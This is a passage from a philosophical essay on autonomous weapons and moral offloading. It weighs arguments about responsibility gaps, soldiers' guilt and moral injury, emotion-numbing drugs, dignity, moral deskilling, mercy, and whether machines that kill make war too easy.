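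Riesen wants to relieve young soldiers, but the operator may be just as young as they are. Others might blame her for deaths she had no practical chance of preventing, and she might come to agree with them and feel guilty for a decision a machine made.

### An extension or an agent

Defenders of delegation therefore face a dilemma. If the weapon merely extends human agency, as a rifle does, then the person who launches it answers for the death, but delegation hasn't spared her from being the killer. If the machine decides for itself, she can say that she didn't choose the victim, but the machine can't answer for the death.

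Schieman and Filler accept the first description and don't promise relief. Schieman expects new weapons to increase the burden of foresight. Danaher accepts the second description for tragic choices and welcomes the responsibility gap. MacIntosh needs the machine to be enough of an agent to relieve the officer, but if he also wants somebody to answer for the deaths, he has to make the officer answerable again.

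The dilemma doesn't arise with human subordinates, because an officer answers for her order and the soldier answers for how he carries it out. A machine that replaces the soldier makes his decisions but can't take responsibility for them.

A defender of delegation could try to divide the decision. In MacIntosh's example of the people in a room, the officer could answer for the attack and leave only the choice of victims to the machine. If the people are morally alike, she need only show that the choice was fair. But if they differ, and the machine kills the father and spares the psychopath, the father's family has a complaint that she can't fully answer. She can only say that the machine usually chooses well, which leaves a gap in responsibility when the choice requires discernment.

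A person can still be answerable for a death without feeling guilty about it. Being answerable means that other people can demand reasons and impose consequences, while guilt is a feeling. Ministers sometimes resign over failures they knew nothing about, and presumably some of them feel no guilt. An officer might put her name to the launch, publish the machine's test results, testify to an inquiry and accept punishment if she had ignored a warning, without ever feeling like a killer. This is probably the most defensible form of moral offloading. Someone who defends it gives up MacIntosh's claim that nobody bears the burden and claims only that the burden is less painful.

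But answering fully might also hurt the officer. To tell the families why their relatives died, she would have to find out who the dead were and watch what the machine did to them, and drone crews find watching such things distressing. She could answer only for the launch and leave the inquiry to others. That would protect her better, but the families would hear less from the person who sent the machine.

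## Whether someone ought to feel guilt for killing

MacIntosh thinks an officer who answers for a machine's killings without feeling guilty has escaped needless pain, but she may instead be failing to feel something she should. In his 2015 draft, he presents guilt about justified killing as a puzzle. A soldier who kills for a good enough reason does the right thing, so she has nothing to feel guilty about. If she kills by accident and wasn't careless, it isn't her fault, so guilt seems out of place there too. Yet soldiers in both situations sometimes feel so guilty that they kill themselves.

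MacIntosh suggests several explanations. Parents take great care to teach children moral rules but say much less about forgiving people who break them, and few people know from experience what counts as a justification in war. Killing also tends to happen amid fear and chaos, which can make it feel worse than it was. He compares this to a short building that looks taller than a distant tower because it is close. Similarly, the soldier's memory of the man she killed can overwhelm her sense of the lives she saved.

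Some guilt is clearly a mistake. Dobos (2022) mentions a case from Nancy Sherman's book *Afterwar* in which a member of the American military suffered moral injury from having been on leave the day a comrade died. But a soldier who shoots someone has at least caused a death. MacIntosh's final explanation is that even a soldier who chooses the lesser evil inflicts an evil on somebody, which could be a reason to feel bad and not just a cause of confusion.

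### Agent-regret and dirty hands

Williams describes a truck driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver feels what Williams called agent-regret, the regret of having caused a harm oneself, even without fault. This differs from both guilt and ordinary sadness. A passer-by might be just as sad about the child, but wouldn't feel any need to make it up to the parents.

MacIntosh accepts that a soldier might be sad that a killing was necessary. But anyone who heard about the killing could feel that sadness, and he doesn't consider whether the soldier has a further reason to be troubled because she killed someone. If Williams is right, she can be troubled without believing that she did wrong. Williams's account doesn't require the feeling to cripple her, so it is no reason to leave a moral injury untreated.

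The political philosopher Michael Walzer defended a stronger claim in a 1973 essay on what he called dirty hands. He imagined a politician who is asked to authorize the torture of a captured rebel leader who probably knows where bombs are hidden in apartment buildings. The politician believes that torture is wrong, but he orders it to save the people in the buildings. Walzer thought that this decision could be right even though it wronged the prisoner, and that a good person who made it would believe himself guilty.

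MacIntosh rejects this kind of guilt. His example is a soldier who kills a child carrying a grenade because the child would otherwise blow up her unit. He appeals to Kant's principle that "ought" implies "can". The soldier had a duty to harm nobody only if she could have avoided harming anyone, and he thinks she could not. But she could have held her fire. The grenade would then have killed her comrades, though she would not have killed anyone. MacIntosh's argument works only if letting people die counts as harming them. Walzer's politician could likewise have refused to order the torture.

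Dirty hands also require a victim who has been wronged. The man who ran towards the hospital ward with a rifle had arguably made himself liable to be shot, so Walzer's argument gives the guard no reason to feel guilty. The argument might apply to the drone crew whose strike killed three innocent neighbours to stop a rocket that would have killed 200 people. MacIntosh's view that guilt is a mistake is therefore most convincing when everyone killed was a legitimate target.

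If guilt about justified killing is a mistake, nothing valuable is lost when a machine makes the decision. A commander who launched the machine still helped to cause the deaths, so she might have reason to feel some agent-regret, though perhaps less than if she had chosen the targets herself. But that doesn't oblige anyone to do the killing in person. Similarly, we don't blame people who always take the bus for avoiding the regret they would feel if they drove and accidentally ran over a child.

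Walzer's view is harder for MacIntosh to accommodate. If the strike wrongs the neighbours, it does so whoever decides on it. Suppose Walzer's politician tells his security chief to do whatever is necessary and not to report back. The politician is still guilty, and he has also avoided finding out what was done. He would be no less guilty if he switched on a machine for the same purpose.

### Numbing soldiers before they kill

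MacIntosh takes up the same question by asking whether armies could give soldiers emotion-numbing drugs before a just killing. Researchers had suggested that beta-blockers might prevent PTSD. In *Helping the Postmodern Ajax*, Kamieński (2012) asks whether using the beta-blocker propranolol this way would be a Faustian bargain. According to the Rotman Institute of Philosophy, the bioethicist Matthew Liao had a similar worry and asked, "Will we get conscienceless soldiers?"

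The philosopher Elisa Hurley explained in *Moral philosopher questions memory manipulation* (2008) that the drugs make memories less vivid, detailed and arousing. A soldier who took one would still know that she had killed someone, so Liao overstated the effect by speaking of wiping out soldiers' memories.

MacIntosh begins with measures he expects few people to oppose. If justice requires a killing, an army may use sound moral arguments to prepare the soldiers who will do it, and offer them therapy afterwards. It may also send only soldiers who will cope well. He then asks why it shouldn't use a drug to turn a vulnerable soldier into one who copes. He adds that it would be monstrous to give an untroubled soldier a drug that made him feel suicidally guilty.

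But a sound argument differs from a drug because the soldier can compare it with what happened. If a chaplain tells her that the man she shot was armed, and she knows he wasn't, his argument won't reassure her, nor should it. A drug would reassure her whether or not the man was armed. MacIntosh replies to worries like this that he is discussing killings that people have already judged to be right. But a soldier has to take the drug before the battle, when nobody can be sure whom she will kill. His example of the monstrous drug shows only that nobody should be driven to suicidal guilt. He concedes that if a soldier ought to feel some guilt, others might shame her into it.

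Hurley (2010), in *Combat Trauma and the Moral Risks of Memory Manipulating Drugs*, urges caution about beta-blockers. As MacIntosh presents her argument, a soldier should ideally feel terrible about a killing for a while and then come to peace with it. A soldier who is untroubled from the start hasn't grasped the magnitude of what she did, and one who never recovers is taking too much responsibility. Hurley also said in 2008 that dampening people's guilt about taking part in wrongdoing could undermine their understanding of their own responsibility. That claim doesn't directly contradict MacIntosh, who assumes that the killing was right.

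MacIntosh replies that even if Hurley's ideal is correct, it would be better to give a soldier the drug than to risk her suicide. He also thinks Hurley is making a virtue of necessity, because people may only admire the soldier who suffers and then finds peace because most of them couldn't find peace any other way. He compares Hurley's view to the argument that God allows evil so that people can show courage and fortitude. He says a world that didn't need those virtues would be better, and so would one in which a pill spared the soldier her period of guilt.

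The same reply seems to apply to grief. Most people can't help grieving when a parent dies, but many would refuse a pill that let them skip it, because grieving is partly a way of recognising whom they have lost. MacIntosh could accept this, since he thinks sadness may be appropriate after a killing. He and Hurley would then disagree only about whether the soldier has anything besides sadness to work through, and agent-regret is a plausible candidate.

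Another objection is that an army of numbed soldiers couldn't tell when a war had become too horrible to continue. MacIntosh suggests leaving a small, representative group without the drug to serve as "moral antennae" for the rest. The army could treat this group as a survey sample. If it included 400 of 10,000 soldiers, the army could estimate what share would find the fighting unbearable without the drug, to within about five percentage points.

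The group of 400 would be much worse at noticing particular wrongs. If a patrol of five soldiers shot a family, the chance that the patrol included any of the 400 would be only about 18%. The army would also expose those 400 people to an injury it thought it could prevent. And although they could report how horrible the war was, they couldn't feel agent-regret on behalf of the others, because agent-regret is regret for what one has done oneself.

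Like the drug, a killing machine lets the killing happen without the feeling, whether or not the killing is right. But the machine avoids some of the drug's problems. MacIntosh thinks a numbed soldier might still condemn herself months later, and might judge herself harshly for having felt so little at the time. He also considers the worry that numbed soldiers couldn't teach their children how bad killing is. If a machine did the killing, the soldier would have no killing of her own to judge, and nobody would have altered her emotions.

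In other ways the machine is worse. A numbed soldier knows what she did, so years later she can reconsider it, decide that she was wrong and apologise to the victim's family. If a machine chose the victim, nobody can do that in quite the same way. Doctors could also wait until after the battle and give drugs only to soldiers who needed them. MacIntosh suggests that they could reduce a guilty soldier's suffering to the level he deserved. But an army has to decide before the battle whether to use a machine, when it knows much less about who will die.

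If machines did all the killing, there would also be no soldiers to sense when something is morally wrong. MacIntosh considers sparing commanders, politicians and programmers by keeping the details of the killing from them, but he is less confident about this than about numbing soldiers. He says of this level of command that "if emotions don't figure here, arguably they never will". He finally suggests that armies might spare some of these people but not all.

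### What a killer owes the person killed

Hurley is mainly concerned with what guilt does for the soldier. Another view is that someone owes it to the dead to be troubled by killing them. Paul Scharre, the author of *Army of None*, is a weapons analyst who served as an Army Ranger in Afghanistan and Iraq, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. In the book, he sees the appeal of sparing soldiers from moral injury but thinks someone should bear the moral burden of war. He worries about what kind of people we would be if we handed that burden to machines.

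The ministers who chose to fight could bear the burden of killing instead of the young soldiers whom Riesen wants to relieve. But they would have to feel that burden, and a minister who reads that a machine destroyed 40 targets overnight may not.

Guilt also has no clear benefit for the dead. If the guard at the field hospital lies awake for a year, the man she shot is no better off. But he may have had a claim to be killed only by someone who could understand that his life mattered.

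Skerker, Purves and Jenkins base an argument on this idea in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*. They start from the traditional view that soldiers on both sides of a war may kill each other if they follow the rules. People normally have a right not to be killed. When a soldier enlists, they argue, we can think of her as giving up part of that right to enemy soldiers, who give up the same part of theirs to her. She doesn't give it up to everyone, so a terrorist who killed her would still wrong her.

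They argue that people can give up rights in this way only to someone capable of having duties. A client may let her accountant see her financial records, but the accountant can't send them to another firm. An executive can't hand his authority in a negotiation to his seven-year-old daughter. Similarly, an officer who may kill enemy soldiers can't transfer that permission to a machine. A rifle raises no such problem, because the soldier chooses the target.

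In their view, a machine can't appreciate the value of a life because it has no projects that matter to it and no sense of its own mortality. A human soldier can appreciate it, so she has "the capacity to suffer over the decision to take a life". She might need a quiet moment afterwards, or talk about the killing later with agent-regret. A wounded soldier therefore has no good reason to resent the enemy soldier who shot him, but he could reasonably resent an officer who sent a machine to do it.

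If they are right, the machine's inability to suffer, which MacIntosh counts as an advantage, is part of what makes it unfit to kill. But they require only that a soldier be capable of grasping what she is doing, not that she feel guilty, and they accept that an experienced soldier may kill without much emotion. Their argument therefore supports keeping a person in the role without showing that this person ought to suffer.

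They offer the argument mainly to explain why many people find these weapons repugnant, and don't expect it to persuade anyone who rejects the equality of soldiers on the two sides. One of them admits he doesn't find death by robot worse than death by terrorist. They also leave aside the more complex case of conscripts, who never chose to enlist.

Even a volunteer might not agree to these terms. Skerker and his co-authors say that soldiers benefit from giving up their rights to one another, partly because the rules protect them from needless suffering. A soldier who could choose the terms in advance might rather face a machine that always recognised surrender than a human who understood the value of life but sometimes shot prisoners in a panic.

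The argument also doesn't seem to cover MacIntosh's clearest cases. The man who ran at the ward arguably lost his protection because he was threatening the patients, not because he had enlisted. If so, nobody needed his permission to stop him, and a machine could have done it without wronging him.

### Dignity and the soldiers who exist

The dignity objection is broader, because it applies whether or not the people killed are soldiers. Christof Heyns, a former UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, argued that a machine "without morality or mortality" can't do justice to the gravity of using force, even if it is more accurate than a person. Others say it reduces its victims to data points. *Crimes of Dispassion* compares autonomous weapons to colonial warfare and genocide, in which the killers classified people by certain characteristics and often killed them dispassionately,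 through systems that diffused responsibility. The comparison is a useful warning about classifying people in order to kill them. But humans carried out those killings, which shows that having a human do the killing doesn't guarantee respect for the victims.

Heller, in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, argues that the critics are comparing machines with soldiers who hardly exist. In a firefight, most soldiers are trying to survive and have no time to contemplate the value of the enemy's life. A bomber crew at 25,000 feet never sees the people it kills, and most drone strikes have targeted people whose identities the crews didn't know. Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, similarly doubts that NATO pilots over Kosovo were thinking about the value of life when they released their bombs at 15,000 feet. He concludes that either all these ways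 of killing threaten dignity or none do. He does think something is lost when no person is left who could show mercy, though saving enough lives could outweigh that loss.

Heller wrongly attributes to a drone pilot the remark that killing people is "like squashing an ant". The speaker was Steven Green, the infantryman whose crimes Schieman discusses, and the Washington Post published the remark in 2006. Green's indifference can't have come from operating drones, and he was hardly a typical soldier.

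Heller is probably right that few soldiers live up to the critics' ideal, but this doesn't show that the ideal is mistaken. Defendants are owed a judge who listens, even though some judges barely do. A critic could accept the comparison and condemn some high-altitude bombing too. The argument by Skerker and colleagues is less vulnerable to Heller's criticism, because it depends on what soldiers are able to understand. They say even an officer who launches missiles from a submarine can think seriously about the people he is about to kill.

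Heller also points out that the person who activates an autonomous weapon can feel the burden of killing, perhaps especially because the weapon is so powerful. This is a good answer to critics who say nobody would feel it. But it doesn't help MacIntosh, because the more the activator suffers, the less the weapon has spared people.

In *Fire and Forget*, MacIntosh answers the dignity objection with four cases. Besides the village with the sentry gun and the executioner, he imagines someone facing capture who can choose between a quick death from a robot and a slower, more painful beheading by a man. Most people would choose the robot, but they could be choosing less suffering, so their choice doesn't show whether they mind being killed by a machine. The person in this case has also consented, unlike most people killed by weapons. A fairer test would compare two equally quick deaths that the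 victim hadn't chosen, one from a machine and one from a soldier.

In the remaining case, the dignity of a murdered person requires the killer's death, and only a robot can reach the killer. This case will persuade only people who already think that dignity can require a killing.

MacIntosh replies more generally that dignity is "a luxury" that must sometimes give way to urgent needs. But dignity could still be a reason to send a soldier when she would do the job as well as the machine. He also concedes that armies may have a duty to respect an enemy's beliefs about dignity, even mistaken ones, and that soldiers might have to give up the safety of using robots and take some personal risks to do so. If soldiers can owe their enemies that much, it is hard to see why they could never owe them some risk to their own peace of mind.

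## Whether people lose moral skill and restraint

Even if soldiers are wrong to feel guilty about a justified killing, a machine that spared them this guilt would also take over the decisions through which they learn when to kill and when to hold back. In *The Future of Military Virtue*, the philosopher Shannon Vallor (2013) warns of moral deskilling, in which people lose the ability to judge and act well because they stop practising.

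She starts from Aristotle, who thought people acquire virtues by habit, much as they acquire skills. People become honest by repeatedly telling the truth, at first with guidance from someone who is already honest. In time they can see what to tell whom, and when, without consulting a rule. This skill isn't enough for virtue, which also requires acting reliably and for the right reasons. But without the skill, even someone with excellent intentions will often do the wrong thing.

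Soldiers learn restraint, courage and compassion partly by deciding whom to attack, when, and with how much force. If machines make those decisions, Vallor argues, soldiers lose the practice, and then the skill and the virtues that depend on it.

Keeping a person on the loop wouldn't prevent this. Some systems give the supervisor only a fraction of a second to veto an attack, and one person may have to watch dozens or hundreds of machines. Vallor thinks such a supervisor may have less discretion than an air traffic controller. She also asks how anyone would become qualified for the job. The first supervisors might be veterans who once chose targets themselves, but their successors would have spent their careers approving a machine's choices.

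Vallor would regret the loss of moral skill even if machines chose better than people. She compares it to the loss of handicrafts, which people mourn even though factories make good pots. The comparison is weak because mistakes in war kill people. If machines killed fewer civilians, it would be hard to tell a victim's family that the army had chosen not to use them in order to preserve soldiers' moral skill. Vallor argues more persuasively in *Armed Robots and Military Virtue* that rules of engagement restrain soldiers partly because people expect soldiers to have virtuous motives. If an army stopped expecting this, fewer of its people would care about following the rules.

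MacIntosh could answer that he wants machines to carry out only required killings, which are rare. Most of a soldier's practice consists of not shooting. A checkpoint guard who lets 499 cars through and fires on the 500th has made 500 decisions about force, and she would keep nearly all of that practice if a machine took over only the last one. But she keeps it only if she is the one who decides which car to fire on. A machine that has to work out for itself which killing is required must assess all 500 cars, so she would lose the other 499 decisions too.

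### Two ways to damage a character

In *A Taste of Armageddon* (2022), Cappuccio, Galliott and Alnajjar ask whether armies are obliged to replace soldiers with machines to reduce moral injury, which they treat as a deterioration of character that just societies are committed to preventing. They consider whether machines would prevent it better than similar measures, and whether using machines this way is ethically desirable. They then compare moral injury with moral deskilling, which they see as the opposite risk to character, and argue that the machines create "problematic trade-offs" for military virtue.

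Other writers sometimes count Cappuccio and colleagues among the defenders of autonomous weapons, because they say that machines could spare soldiers moral injury even without being able to solve complex ethical puzzles. But Cappuccio and colleagues start from that possibility and ask whether it creates an obligation.

Moral injury and deskilling are easier to compare when both are treated as damage to character, but they harm different people. In the American surveys, around 6% of veterans had probable moral injury, whereas deskilling could affect everyone in a unit that stopped making these decisions. A soldier with moral injury usually knows that something is wrong, but a deskilled soldier may feel fine, and the harm will fall on the people she later misjudges. The tradeoff is therefore partly between soldiers who suffer now and strangers who might die later because nobody in the chain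 of command had the skill to judge well.

Vallor would prefer to automate decisions only where human judgment is consistently and gravely inadequate, and to leave all other decisions to soldiers. She would also use AI to train soldiers, for example by giving them feedback on how well their habits match the standards of honour and restraint expected of them. In *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2014), she thinks technology could also improve people's moral skills, but doubts that market and cultural forces are pushing it in that direction.

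Vallor's solution would rule out MacIntosh's main case. MacIntosh wants to spare a soldier who judges well but suffers for it, and Vallor would leave the decision with her because her judgment is adequate. Under this limit, an army could use machines to prevent bad decisions, but not just to relieve soldiers of the pain of making good ones.

### Working at the machine's pace

In *Silicon Valley Goes to War*, the political theorist Elke Schwarz describes a different route to deskilling. She argues that people who work inside a digital system start to reason as the system requires. They come to value speed and optimisation, and to treat moral questions as problems that calculation can solve.

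Schwarz's example is an interface that Arkin and a colleague designed for the robot that checks its attacks against the laws of war. The screen tells the operator whether the software permits an attack, and pressing a button shows the reason, such as a ban on damaging cultural property. Two operators together can override a refusal by entering a key. Schwarz objects that the software can't warn them if it has mistaken a man laying down his weapon for a legitimate target, or if someone has set the acceptable number of civilian deaths too high. The operators may also get used to checking only whether the software permits the attack.

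She draws on research by the engineer Missy Cummings, who found that people using automated decision aids tend to accept the computer's answer without looking for evidence against it, especially when they are in a hurry. Much of the rest of her evidence comes from phones and video games, and she acknowledges that military screens have been studied too little. But military personnel seem unlikely to be immune to this habit.

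Güneysu, in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence without Moral Restraints* (2026), adds an account of how restraint wears away. He relies on the psychologist Herbert Kelman, who in 1973 tried to explain how ordinary people come to take part in massacres. Kelman thought that an order from a legitimate authority makes people feel the moral question is already settled. Routine then divides the work into small steps, which leaves fewer moments when anyone would think to ask the question again. Dehumanisation makes the question seem irrelevant, because the victims no longer count as individuals.

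Güneysu expects autonomous weapons to encourage all of this. After a run of successes, operators may treat the machine's output like an order from a veteran. Their work is reduced to checking and maintenance, and they learn of the dead as numbers.

He finds early signs in Gaza. In Yuval Abraham's disputed report on the Lavender program, one source described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to check that the person was male. At that pace, one officer could approve 180 people in an hour, with no time for the kind of practice Vallor has in mind. Lavender only recommended targets, though.

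Güneysu's other example is weaker. He thinks Israeli soldiers who mocked civilians and filmed themselves demolishing buildings may show the early stages of deskilling, but those soldiers were there in person, and no machine had made the decision for them. He also blames the army's culture and its rules of engagement, and says more research is needed to work out how much AI contributed.

### What evidence there is of lost skill

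Some writers think "deskilling" is the wrong word. The ethicist Nigel Biggar says soldiers will become "differently skilled". Guha and Galliott (2023), in *Autonomous Systems and Moral De-Skilling*, take the question seriously but doubt that the concept suits it. They argue that people in the debate confuse warriors with soldiers and rely on a highly speculative picture of the weapons. Galliott has also used the term himself, in *A Taste of Armageddon*, which he co-wrote.

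The concept of deskilling comes from Harry Braverman's 1974 study of factory work, in which managers separated planning from execution so that cheaper workers could do the job. It fits armies awkwardly, because an infantryman was never a craftsman who controlled his own work, and armies separated planning from execution long before they had computers. A warrior who lives by a personal code loses a great deal when a machine takes over his decisions, but a soldier may lose less, because she already leaves many moral decisions to lawyers, commanders and the people who write her rules of engagement.

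Güneysu replies that a soldier left with lower-level skills is deskilled, whatever term is used. This is true only if the new skills are lower-level. Deciding where a weapon may search for targets, for how long, and when to distrust it could be as demanding as deciding whether to fire a rifle. But far fewer people would make those decisions, so the army as a whole could still lose skill even if a few specialists gained it.

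Güneysu also says that deskilling is well documented in other sectors, such as nursing. But the term can refer to a change in a job or in the people who do it. A hospital deskills a job when it gives a nurse's tasks to a monitor and a less qualified assistant, though the nurse may be as capable as ever. Vallor's argument requires that people themselves lose skill, or that newcomers never develop it.

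There is some evidence from aviation that relying on automation can weaken people's skills. In a 2014 study, Stephen Casner and his colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied the level of automation. The pilots could still fly by hand fairly well, although many said they rarely practised. They had more trouble tracking the aircraft's position without a map display and working out what to do next.

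A more recent case comes from medicine, where Krzysztof Budzyń and his colleagues published a 2025 study of experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. The researchers compared only examinations that the doctors did without AI. The doctors found at least one growth in 28.4% of patients before the clinics introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards, a large drop of about a fifth within months. The researchers didn't assign doctors to use AI at random, so a change in workload or patients could explain part of the drop.

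Both studies suggest that practised people can get worse at noticing and thinking when a machine usually does these things for them. Neither measured moral judgment, which people also exercise at home and with their colleagues. A soldier who never chooses a target still has to decide whether to report a friend who steals, but everyday life gives her no practice at recognising surrender or at weighing the military value of destroying a bridge against the lives of the people crossing it. Those skills are the most at risk. Vallor is right to call deskilling an empirical question, and no published study appears to have tested whether soldiers who work with autonomous systems lose these skills.

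### The soldier who refuses

A conscience can also stop a killing that someone else has ordered. At My Lai in March 1968, American soldiers murdered several hundred Vietnamese villagers. A few soldiers refused Lieutenant William Calley's orders to shoot. Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot, landed between the troops and some survivors, and told his crew to open fire on the Americans if they attacked.

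Soldiers' refusals don't reliably stop a massacre, since most of Calley's men didn't refuse and the killing went on for hours. But officers who want a massacre have to find enough people willing to carry it out. If each of 20 soldiers independently has a 5% chance of refusing, the chance that at least one refuses is about 64%. Twenty copies of one machine will probably all make the same decision, so if the design has a 5% chance of refusing, there is a 95% chance that none of the copies refuse. Real soldiers influence one another, which makes the 64% figure too high, but it also means that one refusal can encourage others.

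MacIntosh's machine is supposed to be morally discerning, so it would refuse Calley's orders too. It might refuse more reliably than a soldier, because it wouldn't fear a court martial or want to please friends. But it would refuse only as long as its owner let it. A government planning an atrocity has to persuade or frighten thousands of soldiers, but could alter thousands of machines with one update. And the governments most likely to order a massacre have the least reason to buy machines that would refuse. The machines in the cheating experiments were already more obedient than people.

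### Mercy at the last moment

Soldiers sometimes hold back even when shooting would be lawful. George Orwell described going out to shoot at enemy soldiers in the Spanish Civil War and seeing one run along the top of a trench, half dressed and holding up his trousers. The man was a legitimate target, but Orwell didn't fire, partly because the trousers made him too obviously a fellow human being.

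This is close to Nussbaum's suggestion that a person who can't face a killing may discover that justice calls for mercy. Her 1993 essay *Equity and Mercy*, which is mostly about punishment, connects mercy with attention to the particular person and circumstances. If an autonomous weapon had made the decision to fire, Orwell would not have seen the man holding up his trousers before the shot.

MacIntosh separates revisiting a decision to kill from reversing it, and argues that sometimes people shouldn't even revisit it. He thinks a person may be "excessively squeamish" until a mission is over, which could stop her from doing something morality requires. In his view, if she knew when she launched the weapon that compassion would tempt her to recall it, she has already taken that compassion into account. It shouldn't count again just before the weapon strikes, though news of a higher death toll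 should.

This is reasonable advice for someone who expects to lose her nerve, but she can predict that she will feel compassion without predicting what will prompt it. Orwell might have known that he would be reluctant to shoot, but he couldn't have known that the enemy soldier would be holding up his trousers. Beforehand, it is hard to distinguish a doubt that repeats an old reluctance from one that responds to something new. If there is time, it is sensible to look again in either case, since doing so does little harm and doesn't commit anyone to calling off the attack. Some of Campo's drone crews held back from strikes because of nothing more than such a doubt.

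MacIntosh's other reply is that some people already know how horrible killing is. He adds that any situation might be morally novel, but that nobody could ever act if that mere possibility required them to reconsider. He is right about the general horror of killing. A soldier who has killed ten people probably won't learn much more about it from killing an eleventh. But she has never met the eleventh person, and the kind of mercy Nussbaum describes depends on who he is.

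If people learn afterwards instead, as MacIntosh suggests, the army gets both the benefit of the strike and a lesson for the next one. That would be a good outcome if the strike was required, but the lesson comes too late for the person killed. As the execution teams showed, people who have already killed someone also have a strong motive to conclude that they were right, and someone who hasn't yet fired has less reason to do so.

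The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because mercy mainly concerns killings that are permitted but not required. Orwell could spare the man with little harm to anyone, but the guard at the field hospital couldn't show the gunman mercy without abandoning the patients. Nussbaum's point does little to weaken MacIntosh's argument when the killing is required. But it matters a great deal if people tend to think killings are required when they aren't, because a last-minute doubt may be the only sign of their mistake.

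### The code in the volunteer's chest

In 1981, Roger Fisher, a Harvard law professor, proposed making killing harder on the person who orders it. An American president could launch nuclear weapons by reading out a code in a calm room, far from anyone who would die. Fisher suggested putting the code in a capsule next to the heart of a volunteer, who would follow the president everywhere carrying a butcher's knife. To get the code, the president would have to kill the volunteer by hand and cut out the capsule. Fisher reported that friends in the Pentagon were appalled, because having to kill someone might distort the president's judgment and he might never press the button.

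MacIntosh's position is nearly the reverse. One of his thirteen cases is the doomsday machine, which retaliates automatically and which nobody can recall. Another is a weapon so terrible that using it would be wrong, although threatening to use it might be right because the threat prevents wars. He suggests that giving a very sophisticated AI control of such a weapon may be safer than trusting people with it. On this view, a president's reluctance is a defect in the deterrent, because the missiles would not deter an enemy who knew that the president could never bring himself to kill the volunteer.

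Fisher's procedure is also a poor test of whether a launch is justified. The president learns nothing from it about the enemy's intentions. It would stop a squeamish president from launching even when he should, but it would not stop a brutal one. It also requires killing an innocent person, though one who volunteered.

But Fisher identified a distortion that MacIntosh neglects. Just as the distant tower in the comparison with the short building can look shorter than it is, a president who thinks about ten million deaths in another country probably feels too little. Killing one person by hand wouldn't give him an accurate sense of the number, but it would make it harder to forget that the number stands for people killed. An officer who hands a killing to a machine is even further from the death. If distance already makes people underestimate deaths, sparing her conscience will make that mistake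 worse.

### Rage and cold killing

Neil Renic and Elke Schwarz argue in *Crimes of Dispassion* that some of the worst violence in history was calm and systematic, and that autonomous weapons are more likely to accelerate this kind of violence than to prevent it. Defenders of these weapons often point out that a machine won't murder prisoners in revenge for a dead friend, and Renic and Schwarz accept that soldiers commit such crimes out of rage, fear and hatred.

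Renic and Schwarz give several examples of processes in which people stop asking whether a particular victim belongs in the category assigned to them. In the Boer War, British columns swept the countryside for guerrillas, counted the killed, captured and wounded in a weekly "bag", and cleared civilians off the land. In the Nazi camps, guards sorted prisoners by coloured triangles sewn to their uniforms. In Vietnam, the American defence secretary Robert McNamara measured progress by the number of enemy dead, which encouraged troops to count almost anyone in ordinary peasant clothing as an enemy. Renic and Schwarz say they are comparing only the processes and don't consider autonomous weapons morally equivalent to genocide.

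An autonomous weapon classifies people too. It turns an image of a person into numbers and uses them to calculate how likely the person is to be an enemy. The person has no way to dispute the result. Renic and Schwarz think war is too ambiguous for this kind of classification, and that uncertainty about who someone is leaves room for moral reasoning, which the machine removes.

They also note that Nazi Germany used new technology partly to avoid the horrors of killing face to face. The killers' distress was an obstacle to the crime, and the regime removed it. MacIntosh would say that he wants to remove the distress only when the killing is required. But the same method also makes wrongful killing bearable, and the people who use it usually claim that their killing is right.

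The examples don't show that dispassion *causes* atrocities. The regimes and armies responsible had decided whom to get rid of, often out of hatred, and then found orderly ways to do it. Kelman thought that hostility towards the victims played a substantial part, though he didn't consider it the main cause. A calm system with a decent aim, such as a vaccination campaign, does no harm by being calm. So a lot depends on the machine's goal. McNamara's body count would be much more dangerous as the goal of an autonomous weapon than as a statistic reported to a general, because the weapon would pursue it without ever feeling that something had gone wrong.

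It is also unclear how much either kind of crime contributes to civilian deaths. Renic and Schwarz cite research by Larry Lewis, who found that close to half of the civilian casualties American forces caused in Afghanistan resulted from people misidentifying their targets. Those casualties were not crimes of rage or of cold policy. A machine that identified targets more accurately might prevent many of them, which is a stronger argument for autonomous weapons than the claim that machines don't get angry.

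### Wars that trouble nobody

If an army can kill without losing soldiers or burdening their consciences, its government may be quicker to start a war. *Drones Risk and Moral Injury* points out that a government can use only as many armed drones as it can find people to operate, and that the United States has had a chronic shortage of operators. Others have attributed the shortage to long shifts, stress and fatigue. The paper suggests that the risk of moral injury may also deter people from the job. If so, moral injury limits how much a government can kill, and a machine that prevented moral injury would remove that limit.

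The American drone programme offers some support for the worry. Officials first justified the strikes as attacks on confirmed, high-level terrorists, but according to Renic and Schwarz, the standard slipped as strikes became routine. Barack Obama said in 2020 that "the machinery of it started becoming too easy", and that he had to impose reforms. Drone crews suffered moral injury throughout, but this evidently didn't stop the standard from slipping.

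MacIntosh leaves to a companion paper the objection that autonomous weapons make killing too easy. On the Blog of the APA, Riesen says that states have strong reasons to spend time and money on any technology that would seriously reduce the risk to their soldiers. His argument suggests an obvious reply to the objection. Every safer weapon makes war less dangerous for the side that has it, so anyone who rejects autonomous weapons for that reason should also object to body armour, field surgery and long-range artillery. Hardly anyone thinks that an army should leave its soldiers unprotected to make politicians more careful.

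The reply is strong against the general objection, but protecting a soldier's body differs from sparing her conscience. Fear of casualties discourages just and unjust wars alike. Conscience, when it works well, discourages unjust wars more, because soldiers are more troubled by killing people who shouldn't die. Unlike body armour, a machine that does the killing removes this restraint.

MacIntosh could answer that conscience doesn't work so well, since soldiers also suffer terribly after killings that were right. If their guilt is often a mistake, it discourages just wars too, including wars to stop a massacre. A soldier also may not feel guilt until she is home, and by then the politicians who sent her may have left office.

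There is also something ugly about relying on soldiers' suffering to restrain their government. A conscript shouldn't have to spend years believing she is a murderer so that a minister will hesitate. But if a machine replaces her, something else must make the minister hesitate, and it must exist before the war starts. A legislature could require the government to win a vote before deploying autonomous weapons, as it might for troops, and to publish how many people those weapons kill. Governments have often resisted such rules even for drones, which still need crews who can refuse to fly them.
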